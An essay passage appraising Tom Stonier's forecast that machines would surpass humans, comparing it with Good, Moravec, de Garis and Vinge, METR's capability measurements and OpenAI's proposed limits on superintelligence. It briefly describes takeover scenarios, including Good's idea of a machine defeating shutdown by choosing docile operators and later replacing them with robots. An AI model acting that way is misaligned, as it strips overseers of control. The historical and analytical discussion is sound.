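The prediction about individual humans still has 74 years to run, but machines have made a strong start. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes successfully half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

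A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in about a year. Stonier gave six or seven years for a tenfold increase in computing power. The two rates measure different things, but the contrast shows that hardware growth alone would have been a poor predictor of the last two years.

The evidence on machines designing machines is more mixed. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either way, computers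 now help design the next generation far more than they did in 1984, but they have not reached the later stage Stonier imagined, in which they no longer need people.

Machines have "started to pass individual humans" if the phrase means doing skilled professional work as well as the people trained for it, and METR's results are good evidence of this. If it means outdoing people in every faculty that Stonier listed in 1984, including human relations and emotional life, software tasks cannot show whether machines have started to do so, because the tasks test few of those abilities. Stonier's own definition of intelligence does not help here because it is based on survival and reproduction.

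Stonier's forecast can be scored without an agreed measure of intelligence if either people or machines are better at everything. If one of two athletes in a decathlon wins all ten events, that athlete is better under any points table. If each wins some events, the result depends on how many points the table gives for each. Before computers existed, people were better than machines at every mental task, and if machines ever do everything better than people, Stonier will have been right by any measure. While each is better at some things, two careful judges can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the forecast has come true, because they value the abilities differently.

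Stonier's wording made his forecast harder to judge than necessary. The 1984 version allowed the next few thousand years, so no earlier result could refute it. The 1991 version can fail by 2100, but only if machines have not even started to surpass individual people by then. Stonier could have named a set of tasks, as he did with chess, and said when a machine would do them all as well as a competent adult. METR's work comes closest to that kind of test, but it needs skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, which is slow and expensive when a single task takes several days.

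## What did he expect to happen to people, and how did he differ from other forecasters?

By 1984, Stonier took it for granted that machines would someday surpass people. The open question for him was how human and machine intelligence would relate, and he thought they would combine.

In the preamble to *Beyond Information*, Stonier described the result as an evolutionary discontinuity, a change in evolution as large as the origin of life. What he called pure intelligence would be a new way of organising matter, energy and life, as life had been a new way of organising matter and energy. He expected the human species to progress into a form that people today would not recognise as human. Since pure intelligence would organise life as well as matter and energy, he evidently did not mean that machines would carry on alone after people had gone.

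That could mean two very different things for anyone alive at the time. People might join themselves to computers bit by bit, living through the change as a child lives through growing up. Or they might die out and leave the world to something they had made. One heading in the book, "The Merger of Individual Human and Machine Intelligence", suggests the first, gentler outcome. But Stonier also quoted Forsyth and Naylor, who had compared genetic engineering and knowledge engineering (building machines that use expert knowledge) to two Pandora's boxes, and guessed that they had let out "the seeds of our successors". That phrase suggests replacement, since a successor is normally somebody else. Stonier did not choose between these outcomes in the preamble, which leaves a large gap in his forecast.

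### The analogy with the origin of life

Stonier compared machine intelligence with the first self-copying molecules, which emerged in a soup of simpler ones. Those molecules were feeble, and nobody could have predicted a horse from them. The crudeness of computers in 1984 was therefore a poor reason to dismiss his forecast, and he had an excuse for describing pure intelligence so vaguely. But the analogy shows only that a huge change can start small, since most feeble things stay feeble.

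Stonier's analogy with the origin of life is much less helpful on who controls the result. People correspond to the primordial soup. Molecules have no interests, so it makes no sense to ask whether the origin of life was good for them or whether they could have steered it, but both questions make sense for people facing machine intelligence. On the traditional theory, the first organisms fed on the soup until they had used it up. Stonier did not conclude that machine intelligence would do the same to people, but that outcome fits his analogy at least as well as a merger does.

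Another theory of life's origin raises the same problem for Stonier. He gave a section of the book to clay minerals, which the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith thought might have been the first things to evolve, with biological life starting as an addition to them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) also mentioned this idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, as a possible precedent for building superhuman intelligence up from people instead of from scratch. But in Cairns-Smith's theory, the newer organic molecules eventually replaced the clay completely.

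Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used almost the same analogy but compared humans to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered a great deal because it came first. They concluded that the values of future intelligences will shape future civilisations, so it matters enormously what the first self-improving machines value. Their version of the analogy is better because people design the machines, whereas primordial soup cannot design anything.

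### Merging with a faster partner

Stonier assumed that machine intelligence could grow without limit and that the human brain could not, which makes a lasting merger of the two hard to picture. If a person and a computer started with equal processing power in a joint mind, the computer would be about 1,000 times more powerful after 20 years at the growth rate he quoted. The person would then supply about a tenth of one per cent of the processing.

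A small part can still direct a large one. A driver controls a car with hundreds of times her own power, but she can see where it is going. If the machine's advantage lies in understanding, its human partner may be unable to tell whether its actions serve her goals.

Chess is a narrow case, and Stonier thought it a superficial one, but it shows that a partnership between people and computers can be temporary. Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players used computers. For some years, good teams could beat the best programs playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

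In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Hans Moravec (1978) had already considered putting human brains into manufactured bodies and objected that the brain's intelligence would still be limited and fixed. He proposed replacing the brain instead. A robot surgeon would write a program that imitates a clump of about 100 neurons, and the patient, fully awake, would press a button to switch between the clump and the program. If the patient noticed no difference, the surgeon would remove the clump and go on to the next, until the whole mind was running on a computer. The patient could then turn up the speed and think a thousand times faster.

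Moravec's scheme at least lets people keep up, but he openly expected them to lose their separate identities. People would copy their minds, merge them and swap memories, until most of what anyone remembered had happened to somebody else. He expected the idea of a separate self to blur into "larger, communal egos", and finally into a single civilisation combining all the life in the solar system. This is close to Stonier's pure intelligence, but Moravec describes how people would get there. If he was right, even a successful merger might leave few individuals.

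### Loving computers and the global brain

Stonier's chapter on the future of machine intelligence deals at some length with what machines might feel. According to the contents list, it covers machine pain, lying computers and "alter ego" computers, and one section is called "The Need for a Limbic System", after the parts of the brain involved in emotion and motivation. He also wrote "A Plea for Loving Computers". That title is some evidence that he did not take friendly machines for granted, since people do not usually plead for what they think is bound to happen.

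Stonier discussed the global brain in two chapters and ended the book with "A Tribute to Teilhard de Chardin". Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest. Heylighen explains in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that Teilhard thought evolution brings growing complexity and consciousness, and that a worldwide network of thought, the noosphere, follows the biosphere. Stonier described a similar step from life to intelligence, in which computers play a large part.

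Heylighen's main objection to Teilhard's school, which also applies to Stonier, is that connecting a great many people does not explain how or why a higher intelligence should emerge from them. Some writers argued that the world's population was approaching the number of neurons in a brain, which they put at 10 billion, but later estimates are nearer 100 billion. In *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, Suber similarly found the thesis of Dyson's 1997 book on global intelligence fascinating but short of detail.

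Free riders, who take the benefits of a group's work without contributing, are another problem. Heylighen points out that single cells evolved into bodies, and individuals into societies, but that such transitions are rare because the group needs ways to stop its members exploiting one another. He is more hopeful about the web, where people can easily share what they know without losing it. That works well for an encyclopedia but less well for the expensive computers behind the leading AI models, because their owners can decide who uses them and for what. A global brain could be very intelligent and still serve a few of its members at the expense of the rest.

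### Should anyone stop?

Stonier saw no need to hurry a process he thought irreversible, but he believed refusing to move forward would be just as mistaken. He argued that technology had steadily improved human life, even though, like fire, it had always been both a threat and a blessing. He ended by quoting the computer scientist Chris Evans, who said the alternative to following knowledge wherever it led was "to live with the insects in the dust".

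This is a weak argument, especially from a man who had written *Nuclear Disaster*. People's good record with tools that cannot think is limited evidence about machines that think better than their makers. People can also give up one dangerous line of work without giving up progress altogether. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and they kept to the agreement.

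Moravec and Vinge had a stronger argument, based on competition. Moravec thought that if the United States alone halted its technology, it would soon lose out to Soviet arms or to its trading partners. If all of humanity halted, he expected a virus or an asteroid to eventually destroy it. Vinge argued that laws against superhuman machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Soviet conduct lends their argument some support, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly went on making them. But competition is a reason to seek agreements that people can check, and it does not show that building the machines is a good idea.

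Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed such an agreement in November 2026. They gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up in capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

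Stonier could have accepted much of this. He recommended roughly the same thing, moving forward without hurrying, and his merger is one way people might become more capable. He differs from Altman and Brockman on what to do if the safeguards are not good enough. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, whereas he made no such exception. One of their reasons, which Stonier did not consider, is that even a perfectly well-meaning machine may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. His plea for loving computers does not solve this problem, which is the driver's problem again.

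### Good, Moravec, de Garis and Vinge

Four other forecasters expected much the same event. The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Moravec wrote his essay in 1978. In 1989 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis wrote about "artilects", his word for artificial intellects that would become vastly more intelligent than people. Vinge's paper came out in 1993.

| Forecaster | How machines get ahead | When | Danger to people |
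|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine designs a better machine, which does the same in turn | Probably before 2001 | Depends on whether the machine is docile |
| Moravec | Computers match the brain's power, then improve their own hardware and software | About 2010 | Machines compete with people for the same niche |
| de Garis | Brain-like computers experiment on their own design | In 20 to 50 years, or 2009 to 2039 | Machines may kill people, and people may fight over building them |
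| Vinge | AI, computer networks, links between people and computers, or better brains | 2005 to 2030 | Extinction, or possibly worse |
| Stonier | Computers acquire every mental faculty and combine with human society | Within decades, centuries or even millennia of 1984 | A blow to human pride, and the end of humanity in its present form |

The difference in mechanism matters most because it largely determines how much time people have. Good, Moravec, de Garis and Vinge all expected progress to speed up sharply once machines could improve machines. Vinge even wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhuman intelligence. That would be too little time for people to merge with machines. Stonier knew that computers helped to design computers, but he did not conclude that progress would speed up sharply, and the merger he expected needs slow change.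 Vinge comes closest to him in taking links between people and computers seriously. He thought such links were probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, since people already have the abilities that are hardest to build.

The dates are less informative than they look. Good's was wrong. Moravec reached 2010 by comparing steps in technology about 30 years apart with steps in the evolution of nervous systems about 300 million years apart, and the result depends heavily on which steps one picks. Vinge gave a range of dates because other enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "in thirty years" for thirty years, and his range does not end until 2030. Stonier's date is the least likely of the five to be wrong, mainly because it is the least specific, even after he narrowed it in 1991 to the 21st century.

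Stonier differed from all of them on danger. Good wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). By 1970 Good had worked out why switching off the power might fail. The machine could recommend older men with no fear for their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. De Garis imagined a war between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terras", who want people to remain dominant. He thought a ban might need a world government, because armies would not trust one another to stop.

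Stonier gave no such warning in the 1984 article or the 1992 preamble, and it would be wrong to call him an early warner about AI. He wrote of a rude shock and a devastating blow to the ego, and he knew that many people would recoil in horror from the idea of evolving beyond humanity, but he treated the horror as something to get over. He came closest to alarm when he mentioned Pandora's boxes, an image he borrowed to make a point about successors. He expected as large a change as the other forecasters did, but was much calmer about it.

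### Who read him

Stonier and the other forecasters took little notice of one another's work. His 1988 paper had six references, none of them to Good, Moravec, de Garis or Vinge. De Garis's essay and Vinge's paper did not exist yet, but Good's article, which was directly on the subject, had been out for 23 years. The index of Stonier's *Beyond Information* (1992) lists Moravec several times but does not list Good. Other scholars also took little notice of the 1988 paper. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted ten citations of it.

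Stonier is also missing from works where a reader might expect to find him. Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993, quotes Good, Moravec and Vinge but omits Stonier, partly because Muehlhauser was collecting ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. De Garis is missing too. Yudkowsky and colleagues do not cite Stonier for their version of the origin-of-life analogy, but they may well have thought of it themselves. Heylighen leaves Stonier out of both his history of the global brain and the list he compiled on Principia Cybernetica Web, *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, so these two omissions reflect one person's judgement.

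Information scientists remembered him better. When Stonier died in June 1999, Søren Brier, who had met him at a conference in Vienna, wrote to his widow. In *It is with great regret*, Brier (1999) told her that he and Stonier had "disagreed very much scientifically" but that he still used Stonier's books. Condolence letters are generous, but Brier did not have to mention the disagreement.
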